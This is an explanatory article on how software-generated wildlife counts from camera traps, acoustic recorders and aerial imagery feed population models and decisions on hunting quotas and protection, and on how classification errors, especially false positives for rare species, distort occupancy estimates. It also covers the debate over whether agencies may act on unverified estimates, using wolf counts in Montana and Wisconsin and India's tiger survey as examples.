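# Automated wildlife estimates in conservation decisions: errors, safeguards and accountability

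## How software turns photographs and recordings into population figures

Wildlife agencies need to know which species live in an area, how many animals there are, and whether their numbers are rising or falling. For most of the past century, biologists found out by counting from aircraft, walking set routes, or going through photographs by hand. Software now does a growing share of this work. It recognises animals in photographs, sound recordings and aerial images, and runs the statistical models that turn thousands of these records into a population figure. An automated estimate is a species record, count or population figure that software produces, wholly or partly, in place of direct human counting.

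Agencies use these estimates to set hunting quotas (the number of animals people may legally kill in a season or area), to decide which species need legal protection, and to grant or refuse permits for construction and energy projects. A wrong figure can harm a population that needed protection. It can also harm people who hunt, farm or build by leading an agency to restrict them without good reason.

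### From the animal to the decision

When a wolf walks past a camera trap, a motion-triggered camera fixed to a tree, its warm, moving body sets off a burst of pictures. Other things set the camera off too, and blank images often make up 60–70% of the total, according to Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days*. The first piece of software is therefore a detector, such as the widely used MegaDetector, which picks out the images that contain an animal and marks the animal's position in each one.

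Next, software called a classifier assigns a species or category to each image or sound, usually with a confidence score. SpeciesNet, which Google made freely available in 2025, chooses from 2,498 categories. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports Google's own test results. The system found 99.4% of the images that contained animals. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct. So out of 1,000 animal photographs, roughly 780 get the right species name, about 45 get a wrong one, and the remaining 170 or so get no species name. These are averages over many species and projects, and the classifier does worse on very rare or easily confused species.

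The project then sets a threshold, a confidence score above which it accepts the label or below which it sends the image to a person. In human review, people check some or all of the software's labels before anyone uses them. The Idaho Department of Fish and Game collects millions of images a year and uses SpeciesNet to sort them by species, but human experts still make the final check (Birch and Morris, 2026, *How our open-source AI model SpeciesNet is helping to promote wildlife conservation*). Cowans (2026) argues in *wildtag.ai* that automated classification has largely removed the manual sorting bottleneck, and that the harder part is now turning the software's predictions into a verified dataset that others can use.

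Software processes sound recordings in a similar way. In the British Bat Survey, volunteers put out recorders, and a program called BatDetect2 identifies species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. Ecologists review the uncertain calls, especially those of species that are rare or hard to identify, and the verified calls are added to the training data. The Bat Conservation Trust processes and publishes the results. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* that the records contribute to national population trends, which inform official assessments of each species' conservation status.

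Images from drones and aircraft add a difficulty because a single frame can hold hundreds of animals, which the software must count as well as identify. Overlapping frames can also show the same animal twice. Video poses similar problems. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Local Ecological Knowledge* counted a very large herd of Cape buffalo using software that followed each animal across a counting line. The researchers kept 2,972 tracks. Human reviewers then checked the clips and found about 700 buffalo that the software had missed and one zebra that it had counted as a buffalo.

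A statistical model then converts the labels and counts into a population estimate for the whole area, including places where nobody put a camera or flew a plane. The agency compares this estimate with a limit. If a management plan requires at least 500 wolves, for instance, an estimate of 620 may allow a hunting season, while 480 may rule one out. The official who signs the decision has probably never seen the original photographs.

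### Errors in the labels

A false positive is a record of a species that was not there, and a false negative is a failure to record one that was present. The invented example below shows how the two errors combine. A classifier has processed 1,000 images, 50 of which actually show a wolf.

| | Software labels it "wolf" | Software gives another label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image shows a wolf | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
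| Image shows no wolf | 20 (false positives) | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of records labelled as a species that are correct, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of the species' real appearances that the system finds, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The software was right about 970 images, so a developer could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy. That figure is nearly useless to anyone interested in wolves, because most of the images contained no wolf and were easy to get right.

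Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the project raises it so that only 35 "wolf" labels remain, 30 of them correct, precision rises to 86% and recall falls to 60%. The better setting depends on how the labels will be checked and used. The British Bat Survey sets its thresholds to detect as many bats as possible and relies on experts to remove the mistakes. A project without experts may prefer fewer, more reliable records. Ammar and colleagues recommend that projects set such thresholds in advance, ideally with the people who will use the results.

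Filling in the table requires knowing what each image shows. That knowledge usually comes from an expert's label, and experts can't always identify the animal. In *A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery*, volunteers and experts marked waterfowl in drone images from New Mexico. The two groups' counts agreed 91%, and the experts generally agreed on whether a bird was a duck, a goose or a crane, but they could not agree on the species of duck. Their labels would therefore not have been a reliable standard for testing how well software identifies those species.

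### From labels to occupancy and abundance

Occupancy is the share of sites where a species lives. It is estimated from repeated surveys because an animal can be present and go unrecorded. For example, cameras might run for five weeks at each of 100 sites, with a 30% chance each week of photographing wolves at a site where they live. The chance of missing them in all five weeks is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the cameras will record wolves at about 83% of the sites that have them. If the cameras photograph wolves at 50 sites, the estimate is 50 ÷ 0.83, or about 60 occupied sites. The model estimates the weekly chance of a photograph from the pattern of weeks with and without one.

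This arithmetic corrects for false negatives but not false positives, so a single coyote that the software labels as a wolf can cause a site without wolves to be counted as occupied. Statisticians have developed separate models to account for false positives.

Abundance, the number of animals in a population, is harder to estimate because ten photographs may show ten wolves or the same wolf ten times. Capture-recapture addresses this by measuring how often known individuals are seen again. If researchers mark 40 turtles, later catch 50, and find marks on 20 of them, they infer that they had marked about 40% of the population, which gives an estimate of 40 ÷ 0.4, or 100 turtles. The estimate is reliable only if marked and unmarked turtles are equally easy to catch and few turtles arrived, left, were born or died between the two catches. The US Geological Survey (USGS) reports that its scientists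 use machine learning to inform capture-recapture work on box turtles, which guides management by the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Park Service. It is also applying AI to a platform that identifies individual trout by their spots.

Where individuals look alike, researchers can use their distance from the camera instead. Cameras are more likely to miss animals that are farther away, so a model of how detection falls with distance can estimate how many were missed. Software can also take over the work of measuring these distances. *Deep in the Jungle* (2026), a paper on estimating chimpanzee populations from camera traps, reviews earlier research in which this cut manual effort by more than a factor of ten.

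Bias is error that pushes an estimate in one direction and does not shrink as more data are collected. The developers of Njobvu-AI, a tool for building custom classifiers, tested a model on camera-trap images from a reserve in Malawi. *Developing custom computer vision models with Njobvu‐AI* reports that the software's counts were significantly too low for 15 of 32 species. The shortfall was worst for animals that gather in groups, such as guineafowl (22%) and eland (14%). The missed animals were often far off or partly hidden, so taking more photographs of the same kind would not correct the undercount.

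An uncertainty interval is the range an estimate is reported to lie in, given the assumptions of the model that produced it. Suppose an agency reports 400 deer with an interval of 350 to 450, but the software consistently missed one deer in five and the model did not allow for this. The real number is then about 500, outside the interval, and further surveys will only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Doubt about the model's assumptions is called structural uncertainty, and published intervals usually leave it out. Agencies can expose it through independent validation, which means testing the estimate against data or a method that played no part in producing it.

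### Two kinds of automation

"AI counting wildlife" covers two separate jobs, recognition and calculation. In recognition, software classifies what a photograph or recording contains. In calculation, a model estimates population size from those records and a set of assumptions about how animals move, how far away a camera can detect them or how often observers miss them. Some population models use no image recognition.

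Errors can arise in either labelling the animals or estimating their population, even when the other is done well. If every label is correct but the analyst assumes each camera covers 100 square metres when it really covers 50, the estimated density will be half the true value, and checking the photographs won't reveal the mistake. Idaho's camera-based wolf estimate depended on assumptions of this type. A sound model can also produce a wrong wolf estimate if coyotes are labelled as wolves.

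Thornton and colleagues, a team from Washington State University and Google, ran camera-trap images from Washington, Montana and Guatemala through SpeciesNet with no human review. They fitted occupancy models to the results and compared these models with the same kind fitted to experts' labels. Washington State Magazine reports that the two matched in roughly 85–90% of cases, with more divergence for rare or difficult species. This is encouraging evidence that the software can recognise species, but it doesn't test the models' assumptions. Both sets of labels went into the same type of model, so a wrong assumption could have affected both without making them disagree. The result also may not hold for other software or places. *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, which tested two other classifiers and a group of citizen scientists on 51,588 expert-labelled images, warns that performance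 can vary widely between species and between day and night.

### Why agencies automate, and what they are replacing

The most pressing reason to automate is the volume of images. Camera-trap projects routinely generate millions, and people still often do the final verification, according to The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026). A team of undergraduates and a graduate student in Thornton's group needed six to seven months, sometimes a year, to label a set of images, while the automated process takes days. In the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area in northern Australia, MegaDetector cut the number of images that rangers had to analyse from 925,088 to 172,290, and processing time from six months to two, according to Xinhua's *AI cuts wildlife monitoring workload for Indigenous rangers in Australia* (2026). The University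 of Queensland's *AI could help endangered birds* (2026) reports that software processes drone images of birds 85 times as fast as people do, but works best for large birds in open habitat.

Observers on aerial surveys often have to fly only 30 to 80 metres above the ground to see the animals, and crashes have killed wildlife workers. Cameras can fly higher, or on a drone with nobody aboard. They also leave a permanent record, so anyone who doubts a count can redo it later. *Remote sensing and machine learning to improve aerial wildlife population surveys* (Converse, Lippitt and colleagues, 2024) lists these among the reasons US agencies want to switch to cameras. It also acknowledges the up-front costs, which include equipment, data storage and technical staff that wildlife agencies generally do not have.

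Human counts contain errors too, so the software should not be compared with a perfect one. Davis, Silverman and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in aerial survey count data*, measured the errors trained observers make. Two observers sat on the same side of a plane flying over the Gulf of Mexico at 110 knots, 61 metres up. Each independently recorded the waterbirds they saw in a strip 200 metres wide. Of 5,382 records, 36% had no match from the other observer. Davis and colleagues call this a worst case, since some birds may have flown off before the second observer could see them. In another 14% of records, the two observers named different species.

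The same team also gave an online quiz to 78 people, including trained aerial observers. Participants had ten seconds to look at each photograph of a flock of known size. For flocks of 200 to 1,000 birds, their answers ranged from 40% to 150% of the true number, and most errors were undercounts. Neither experience nor confidence made a difference to the scores.

Large mammals are easier to count, but observers still miss some. *Testing the Accuracy of Aerial Surveys for Large Mammals* reports an experiment in which observers overlooked 24% of African savanna elephant herds but only 13% of individuals, since big herds are hard to miss. *Three Decades of Monitoring Reveal That Differing Population Trends of Large Herbivores* describes surveys at Gonarezhou National Park in Zimbabwe, where teams have kept their technique consistent since 1980. If they miss about the same share of elephants each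 time, the total will be too low but the trend will be roughly right. If an agency switches from observers to software partway through such a series, the figures may jump for reasons unrelated to the number of elephants, because the two methods miss different animals. Software also can't count animals hidden under trees, which neither cameras nor people can see.

These tools are now widely used. Many state wildlife and transportation agencies in the US and Canada run SpeciesNet, according to Birch and Morris. Caltrans, California's transportation department, has been looking for a system to process camera-trap images from its 12 districts. The US Fish and Wildlife Service is a partner in *Implementing AI-assisted Aerial Surveys for Waterbird Population Monitoring*, a project on whooping cranes and waterfowl on the Texas coast. *Inside the $100M AI bet to track wildlife across the Amazon*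 (Cornwall, 2026) describes a plan to follow the region's animals in real time. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development and Operations* (2025) found that the department's list of AI uses had grown from 38 to 180, though the list covers all AI, not only wildlife work. These examples show how many organisations have the tools, but are much weaker evidence of how many quotas or permits depend on them.

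### The decisions that rest on the figures

Converse and colleagues also give the clearest list of what agencies do with aerial counts. The list comes from a working group convened by the Fish and Wildlife Service, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, USGS and the Missouri Department of Conservation. In workshops from 2021 to 2023, members set out the decisions for which they needed wildlife counts, focusing on waterbirds and marine wildlife. The decisions fell into two groups.

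Some conservation decisions concern the removal of animals. Agencies use counts to set hunting quotas, season dates and hunting areas. Counts also inform commercial and subsistence harvests, permits to take animals for science, and limits on incidental take, which means killing or harming animals during some other activity. Sometimes the aim is to reduce a population, as when a species damages crops or is invasive.

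The rest concern how populations change and what people do to their habitat. Agencies use counts to plan species recovery, choose which habitat to conserve, and judge whether the effort worked. Developers and regulators also use them. An offshore energy project, for example, may disturb marine wildlife for years, so they use survey data in planning, permitting, measures to limit harm, and checks after construction.

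These decisions do not all need the same quality of evidence. A rough trend may be enough to show that a wetland project is helping ducks, but setting a quota close to the most a population can sustain requires an accurate estimate of the population's total size. Converse and colleagues include the precision needed for each kind of decision in their list of questions that still need research.

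## Three views on how far automated estimates should be trusted

People who work with automated estimates know that they contain errors, but disagree about what an agency should do about those errors before it acts. Some researchers and agencies would act after light checking, because delay also harms wildlife and most conclusions hold despite the errors. Many ecological statisticians would use the figures only after someone has measured the errors and accounted for them in the model. Critics of official counts of wolves and other large carnivores would not let an agency loosen protection based on an estimate that outsiders have not verified.

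The case for speed comes mostly from people who sort camera-trap photographs, and the statisticians analyse the resulting labels. The carnivore critics worry mainly about how population size is calculated, sometimes from records that no image classifier has processed. Part of the disagreement arises because a claim that holds for automated sorting may not hold for automated calculation of population size.

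### Acting quickly, with light checking

Thornton's team at Washington State University starts from the harm caused by delay. If labelling takes seven months, managers are always responding to conditions from seven months earlier. A hypothetical population shrinking by 30% a year would lose another 19% while students were still labelling the photographs. "If we can process data faster, we can respond faster," Thornton told Washington State Magazine.

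The team also argues that critics hold the software to the wrong standard. Dan Morris of Google, a co-author, said that the study tested whether the ecological conclusions would be "basically the same", not whether the AI got every image right. For most species, the conclusions were basically the same. This is because a camera has many weeks to record a species, so one missed or mislabelled photograph will often not change whether an occupancy model treats the site as occupied.

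On this basis, the team recommends in its summary in The Applied Ecologist a fully automated workflow for national and international monitoring programmes, including those that cover threatened species. Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data labelled by a machine learning model*, had already proposed analysing machine-labelled images from Central Africa without manual validation.

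For many projects, the realistic alternative to automated labels is leaving the photographs unexamined. The Snapshot Serengeti project in Tanzania collected images faster than its volunteers could label them. Birch and Morris report that Todd Michael Anderson of Wake Forest University is now running about 11 million of them through SpeciesNet in days. Anderson can also process images on a laptop in the field and move the cameras in response to the latest sightings. A mistake there does little harm, since the worst result is a badly placed camera.

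Thornton's team studied a small subset of the species that cameras record, and says that many other uses of camera-trap data still need human review, as do very rare and easily confused species. The exception for very rare species partly conflicts with the recommendation for threatened species, many of which are rare.

Agencies make a related argument for population models. Montana's wildlife agency used to track wolves with minimum counts, which include only the animals that staff can confirm. As the population grew, the limits of this method became clear and the state moved to a model. *Appendix 6* (Sells, Sipe and colleagues, 2026), a technical summary of the latest version, describes the model as a framework that its developers always meant to revise as new data arrived.

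In July 2026 the agency based its proposed wolf quota on this version before any journal had reviewed it. Quentin Kujala, the agency's chief of conservation policy, pointed out that the commission that sets quotas would soon revisit the decision because it was only "one year away from the next model run" (Drew, 2026, *Montana FWP*). A figure used for one season arguably needs less proof than one used for a decade.

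### Measuring the error first

The Mammal Society, a British conservation charity, accepts that software can identify species faster than people and sometimes more consistently, but it objects to using the raw output. Its position statement, *Use of AI in Conservation*, identifies false positives as the main problem and says they occur even when users take every precaution. It warns that "even small numbers of false positives can cause extreme bias in population estimates", which is especially harmful for rare or threatened species.

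The "wolf" labels in the earlier invented example would be less reliable if wolves were rarer. With 50 wolf images in 1,000, two-thirds of the classifier's "wolf" labels were correct. If the same software, with the same error rates, processed 1,000 images of which only five showed a wolf, it would find four of them and add about 21 false ones, so only 16% of its "wolf" labels would be correct. The share falls because there are far fewer wolves to find and slightly more other images to mislabel.

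The Society asks users to take five steps:

- set a high confidence threshold before accepting a species label;
- favour precision over recall;
- have people validate the labels and feed their corrections back to the software;
- use statistical models that explicitly include classification error;
- acknowledge the biases that may remain.

The preference for precision comes from standard occupancy models, which correct for missed animals but not for false records. Discarding a doubtful record is therefore safer than keeping it. The British Bat Survey can keep doubtful records because experts check them afterwards. The two approaches are compatible because each includes a step that deals with the errors it allows.

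The Society also wants continuous verification as developers update their models. Otherwise, a new software version could make a population appear to rise or fall when its size has not changed.

Cowans and colleagues (2024) are more enthusiastic about the technology. In *Improving the integration of artificial intelligence into existing ecological inference workflows*, they write that ecologists should embrace "black box" classifiers, whose inner workings users cannot inspect, but that widespread use requires formal links between the classifiers and the statistics. They argue that researchers lack clear guidance on how much of the labelling to automate, what to do with confidence scores and which statistical model to choose. Confidence scores are especially easy to misread, because a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right unless someone has checked it against known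 images.

They also distinguish sensor errors from classifier errors. If a hedgehog walks past without triggering the camera, there is no image to relabel, so the analyst has to estimate such misses from repeated surveys. If the camera photographs the hedgehog but the software labels it a rat, a person can find the mistake by checking a sample of images. An analyst who doesn't separate the two kinds of error may correct for one and leave the other in the estimate.

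Sara Beery, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the general case for this position in *AI & Ecology* (2026). Beery argues that ecologists have always worked with imperfect observations, which can still support sound conclusions "if modeled correctly". Beery prefers systems that direct human attention where it is most useful over "(error-prone) full autonomy", and adds that AI cannot reliably create information that nobody collected. For example, no correction can show how many animals live in a valley that has never had a camera or a survey.

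The people on the two sides overlap. Beery and Morris co-wrote an earlier paper on labelling camera-trap images, and Beery also co-wrote *Essential tools but overlooked bias*. That paper recommends that analysts account for classification quality because poor precision and recall can substantially bias occupancy models.

### Verifying before loosening protection

Adrian Treves of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Francisco Santiago-Ávila, who works for two wildlife advocacy organisations, ask whether anyone outside the agency has shown that the final estimate is right. In *Estimating wolf abundance with unverified methods*, they object to new population models that three US states adopted while expanding the killing of wolves. Better image recognition would not resolve their objection, because the Wisconsin method they examine in most detail starts from tracks that people find in the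 snow.

They set four tests for a counting method. Its margin of error should be narrow. Its estimates should not be consistently too high or too low. It should meet both standards even when conditions change, and independent researchers who repeat the work should get the same result. A method can pass one test and fail another. They write that a narrow margin around a biased figure gives "false confidence about a poor approximation of reality".

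Treves and Santiago-Ávila's main concern is that a model tested under one set of conditions may not work under another. Suppose a model predicts where wolves live from forest cover, farmland and roads. If hunters kill a third of the wolves in one season, the forest and roads will still be there, so this part of the model will predict as many occupied areas as before. Even careful tests done while the law protected wolves cannot show how well the model performs once hunting begins. Treves and Santiago-Ávila compare using it anyway to treating a patient with a therapy that doctors have validated only for a different illness.

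Other critics of state wolf counts share the concern without rejecting models. In *Methods to estimate population sizes of wolves in Idaho and Montana* (2024), Scott Creel accepts that biologists can almost never count a population completely and so must estimate it, but he objects to departures from well-established ways of doing so. Yellowstone Ecological Research Center, an independent research group, argues in *Counting Wolves for Decision-Making* (2023) that Montana's model at the time understated its uncertainty and could not detect change in the population. The group also recommended numerous improvements to the model.

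The same argument arises where there is no hunting quota. *How “science” can facilitate the politicization of charismatic megafauna counts* (Gopalaswamy, Elliot and colleagues, 2022) examines India's official tiger survey, which combines camera traps, foot surveys and statistical models. The survey estimated that India had about 1,411 tigers in 2006 and 2,967 in 2018, and the prime minister announced that the country had met its target of doubling its tigers. Gopalaswamy and colleagues call that claim indefensible because the estimates relied mainly on a model that predicts tiger density from signs such as tracks and droppings, and its predictions varied too much between places and years. They do not deny that tigers are increasing in some areas.

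Gopalaswamy and colleagues use the term "political populations" for trends that governments or other groups assert without good evidence because the numbers suit a wider agenda. An inflated national total can also hide local losses. India, using an older method, claimed 3,642 tigers when none were left in two important reserves. Gopalaswamy and colleagues would replace national totals with intensive surveys of the main breeding populations at least once a year, and would track only occupancy across the wider landscape.

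### What all three accept

None of these people asks for a perfect count or proposes taking humans out of the process altogether. Treves and Santiago-Ávila acknowledge that counting wolves is difficult and expensive, and that the results are often disputed whatever the method. Thornton said the team was not trying to replace people. Ammar and colleagues, whose review of AI in applied ecology draws on researchers from universities, charities and government bodies, want experts to keep responsibility for interpreting the results.

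The three groups also agree that a model's average performance is a poor guide to how well it handles rare species, and that a false record and a missed animal can have very different consequences. Ammar and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report results separately for different species, habitats and regions, and warn users when they apply a model in conditions where it hasn't been tested. All three groups would accept most of this advice, but they disagree about whether an agency may act on a model's estimates before anyone has followed it.

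### Where they part

Thornton's team relies on repeated observations to keep label errors small in the final figure. Repetition helps with missed animals, since a wolf that the software misses this week may turn up next week, but it also creates more chances for false positives. If a site has no wolves but the software has a 2% chance each week of reporting one, the chance of at least one false report is about 10% after five weeks and 33% after twenty. How much label errors matter also depends on what the agency wants to know. A model may show correctly that lynx prefer higher ground while overstating how many sites they occupy, and a quota usually depends on the total.

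**Whether corrections work outside the test site.** Correcting for errors requires knowing how common they are, and the rate can change with the place, the equipment and the mix of species. The Washington State team expects its approach to work across many study areas because SpeciesNet was built for a wide range of ecosystems. In allAfrica's *AI in Nature Conservation* (2026), South African conservation scientists argue that identification systems need special training for each ecosystem and type of hardware. For example, they say software trained on city recordings wrongly detects pigeons everywhere in a natural area.

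Monchy (2025) addresses a further statistical problem in *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models with identification errors*. The same records can sometimes fit two explanations equally well, such as a widespread species with few false reports or a scarcer one with many. The analyst needs outside information about the error rates to choose between them. If that information comes from a different forest, the correction may be wrong too.

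Human review can miss errors in automated estimates. A person who checks every image labelled "wolf" will find the coyotes among them, but not the wolves that the software labelled "coyote" or "blank". Even checking every image does not test the population model. Gopalaswamy and colleagues say that the external researchers India brought in certified its 2018 tiger report instead of examining whether its data and methods could measure a change in numbers. The South African scientists also worry that, in the longer term, automated identification could speed the loss of the taxonomic expertise needed to correct the software.

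If errors are as likely to be too high as too low, acting quickly will sometimes hurt wildlife and sometimes hurt hunters or farmers, but may still be better than waiting. Treves and Santiago-Ávila believe that the errors in Wisconsin lean towards overcounting, which makes more killing look safe. They would prefer a method that errs on the low side, but that also has drawbacks. Lingenfelter reports in *Montana Fish and Wildlife Commission Adopts Reduced Wolf Harvest Quota* that commission member Ian Wargo called the state's new wolf estimate "overly conservative" and wanted more wolf hunting because numbers of hoofed animals were low in northwest Montana.

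### Who must prove a new method right

Treves and Santiago-Ávila place the burden of proof on the new method's proponents, who should invite independent review, show that the method passes the four tests and correct it where it fails, until wolf scientists reach a consensus. The older methods, which depend on finding marked animals again, went through the same process.

There are good reasons to put the burden on the agency. It holds the records, and outsiders cannot check a figure without them. Treves and Santiago-Ávila had been waiting more than nine months for Wisconsin's data when they wrote. They also say that political appointees increasingly press government scientists for answers that politicians like, which makes an agency's own assurance less convincing. Mistakenly allowing a hunt is also harder to undo than mistakenly postponing one, because an agency can open the season the next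 year but cannot bring back a pack that hunters have killed.

The main objection is that wildlife managers cannot wait for scientists to agree on a new method. Treves and Santiago-Ávila themselves say that consensus on older methods took about a century, but a wildlife commission has to set a quota every year. Refusing to use a new estimate may leave an older and worse one in place. Restrictions can also do lasting harm to people, since a farmer who loses calves to wolves does not get them back if a later count is higher.

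US law does not settle how far automated estimates should be trusted. The Endangered Species Act requires the government to decide which species to protect "solely on the basis of the best scientific and commercial data available". This wording requires a comparison of the available evidence but sets no minimum standard for its quality. An agency can argue that an unverified estimate is the best available, and its critics can reply that a method nobody else can reproduce is not scientific.

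Montana's experience in 2026 shows why the wording of the rule matters. The state's published, peer-reviewed model estimated 1,094 wolves, and the new version estimated 725. Montana Fish, Wildlife & Parks recommended cutting the quota from 450 to 250 (*Montana wolf regulations proposal released for public comment*, 2026). Lingenfelter reports that critics on both sides objected to relying on a model that had not been peer-reviewed. A ban on all unreviewed estimates would have kept the higher population figure in use, and with it the case for the higher quota, while a rule against loosening protection without verification would have allowed the cut.

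Peer review is also a weaker test than independent validation. Reviewers judge whether a method is reasonable on paper, and the older Montana model had passed that test before the agency concluded that a different model was more accurate. Critics have also been expected to pass peer review. Lundquist reports in *New Research Suggests Montana FWP Wolf Count High* that the agency questioned a paper by the Yellowstone group because the group had released it before peer review.

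Even the narrower rule needs a baseline for judging whether a decision loosens protection. The commission eventually set the quota at 300, which was stricter than the previous year's 450 but looser than the 250 the agency had recommended.

Kujala's argument that the state can correct a mistake the following year has a similar gap, because it works only if the next year's estimate will reveal the mistake. The Yellowstone group complained that the earlier model could not detect change. An agency that wants to rely on yearly correction therefore has to show at least that its method would detect a decline.

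Running the old and new methods side by side is a partial answer. Wisconsin did this for several years, and Treves and Santiago-Ávila praise the state for it. Montana published both of its estimates in 2026. The comparison shows the public how much of an apparent rise or fall comes from the change of method. But the two methods may share data and assumptions, so their agreement would not prove either one right.

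## How small errors in labels and counts become large errors in population figures

Most of the error starts when software or a person labels an image, and it grows in the population model. How much it distorts the figure an agency uses depends on how that figure is calculated from the labels. Repeated surveys reduce the effect of some mistakes but increase the effect of others. For example, software that wrongly reports a rare species in one survey out of a hundred can nearly triple the share of sites where the species appears to live.

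### False records of a rare species

Suppose an agency puts cameras at 200 sites and divides the season into 20 surveys of a few days each. The species lives at 20 of the sites, so true occupancy is 10%. At an empty site, the software has a 1% chance in each survey of falsely reporting the species. Over 20 surveys, each empty site has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one false record, so about 33 of the 180 empty sites will look occupied. If the cameras also find the species at all 20 occupied sites, the agency will have records from about 53 sites, and apparent occupancy will be about 26%.

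A standard occupancy model makes this slightly worse. Suppose the cameras have a 30% chance in each survey of recording the species at a site where it lives. The 20 occupied sites then produce about 120 records, or six each, while the empty sites produce about 36 false ones, usually one each. The model assumes that the species lives at all 53 sites with records and is equally easy to record at each. That averages only three records per site, so the estimated chance of detection falls to about 14% per survey. At that rate the cameras would miss the species at about 5% of occupied sites, so the model adds sites to account for these. It puts occupancy at about 28%, nearly three times the true figure, even though roughly three-quarters of the records are correct.

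Missed animals cause much less error. If the software overlooked half of the real appearances, the chance of recording the species in each survey would drop from 30% to 15%. Over 20 surveys, the cameras would still find the species at about 96% of the sites where it lives, and the model would correct for the rest.

The same 1% error also matters less for a common species, because there are fewer empty sites where a false record can appear:

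| Sites where the species lives | Empty sites with a false record | Sites with any record | True occupancy | Apparent occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 53 | 10% | 26% |
| 80 | 22 | 102 | 40% | 51% |
| 160 | 7 | 167 | 80% | 84% |

Real photographs show a similar pattern. The images in *Essential tools but overlooked bias* came from 35 cameras in Doñana National Park in southwestern Spain. Three mammal specialists checked the labels of 51,588 images, 60% of which were empty. The researchers compared these labels with those from volunteers on the Zooniverse website and from two classifiers. They had trained one, EfficientNet, largely on photographs from the park. The other, DeepFaune, was an existing classifier whose training images came from a wider range of places. They then fitted the same set of occupancy models to each group's labels for the first 30 days. The typical occupancy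 that each predicted across the park was:

| | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 98% | over 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Badgers | 76% | 83% | 54% | 69% |
| Rabbits and hares | 24% | 17% | 55% | 76% |

Deer were present nearly everywhere, so false records could do little to make them seem more widespread than they were. Rabbits and hares appeared in only 439 images, fewer than 1% of the total. If a classifier mistook 1% of the other images for a rabbit or hare, it would add about 510 false records to at most 439 real ones. Badgers appeared in even fewer images. Estimates based on EfficientNet's labels were too high where badgers were scarce and too low where they were common. EfficientNet found a larger share of the badger images than the volunteers did, but the volunteers' labels gave a better estimate.

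The volunteers did best on precision, probably because the project usually accepted a species label only after five people had agreed on it. But they took 443 days to classify about 677,000 images, which EfficientNet could have processed in about 21 hours. The experts also had to correct some of their own labels. When they rechecked the 1,357 images that they had called empty but MegaDetector had not, they changed 370 of the labels.

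The researchers then simulated a landscape where they knew how widely a species occurred. The imaginary species lived in 20%, 50% or 80% of the landscape, and surveys of 200 sites had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of finding it where it was present. They lowered precision and recall separately, from 100% to 50%, and refitted the occupancy model each time. Precision had by far the strongest effect on the accuracy of the estimates, about 23 times that of recall on a common scale. Errors were also larger for rarer species.

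In the simulation, when precision was low, estimates were worse for species that were easier to detect. Precision is the share of records that are correct, so at 50% precision there is one false record for every real one. If cameras record the species twice as often, they also produce twice as many false records, which reach more of the sites where the species is absent. The simulation scattered false records at random, but real ones often cluster where a look-alike species lives, so the exact size of these effects may differ in the field.

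### Why other studies found less harm

Thornton's team made the same kind of comparison with far more images and found much less distortion. AcademicJobs' *WSU's AI Revolution*, a secondhand summary on a recruitment website, reports about 3.8 million photographs from 1,227 cameras. It says the automated and expert models agreed on the direction of an effect, such as whether a species becomes more common with elevation, in 83–97% of cases. Their occupancy estimates differed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average, even though the software got about 20% of its identifications wrong.

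An average difference of 0.05 is small for an animal that lives at 80% of sites, but for one that lives at 10%, it could mean an estimate of 15%, which is 50% too high. An average over many species will mostly reflect those common enough to model well. *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, the Central African study that proposed skipping manual validation, used a classifier for 26 species or groups but compared occupancy for only four.

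The two teams also prepared their labels differently. The Doñana researchers set DeepFaune's confidence threshold at 0.25, the lowest the program allows, and EfficientNet's lowest score was about the same. Accepting scores this low lets in many doubtful labels. According to AcademicJobs, Thornton's team tried thresholds of 50%, 85% and 95%. It also removed species whose known range does not include the study area, and used neighbouring photographs in a sequence to smooth out odd labels. Smoothing matters because a single wrong frame is enough to record a species as detected in a whole survey. These choices may explain part of the gap between the two results.

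However, a high confidence threshold does not guarantee correct labels, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a look-alike. *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring* (2023) found enough misclassification in a Utah study to produce wrong occupancy estimates. Accepting only labels with at least 95% confidence did not consistently help.

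The two teams also estimated different things. Thornton's team mainly studied how species respond to their surroundings. As in the earlier lynx example, these relationships can still be detected despite errors that make a total badly wrong. Suppose a species lives at 30% of high sites and 10% of low ones, and there are equal numbers of each. If 18% of the empty sites get a false record, the species will appear at 43% of high sites and 26% of low ones. The model still shows correctly that the species prefers high ground, though the preference looks weaker than it is. However, the estimate of total occupancy rises from the true 20% to 34%.

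Such a preference is sure to remain only if false records are spread evenly across the landscape. Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, show the effect of uneven errors. They used 82,300 labelled images from 176 cameras in the Maasai Mara, a savannah in Kenya, and 40,308 from 148 cameras in and around Bardia National Park, a dry forest in Nepal. They trained classifiers on part of each collection and used the rest to compare the software's labels with the experts'. They also deliberately degraded the training data by mislabelling between 1% and 50% of the images or discarding up to 99%.

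The estimated number of species at each camera was close to the experts' figure, even when 10% of the training labels were wrong or half of the training images were removed. This measure can hide errors because a species needs only one correct record at a camera to count, and if the software misses one species and wrongly reports another, the total stays the same.

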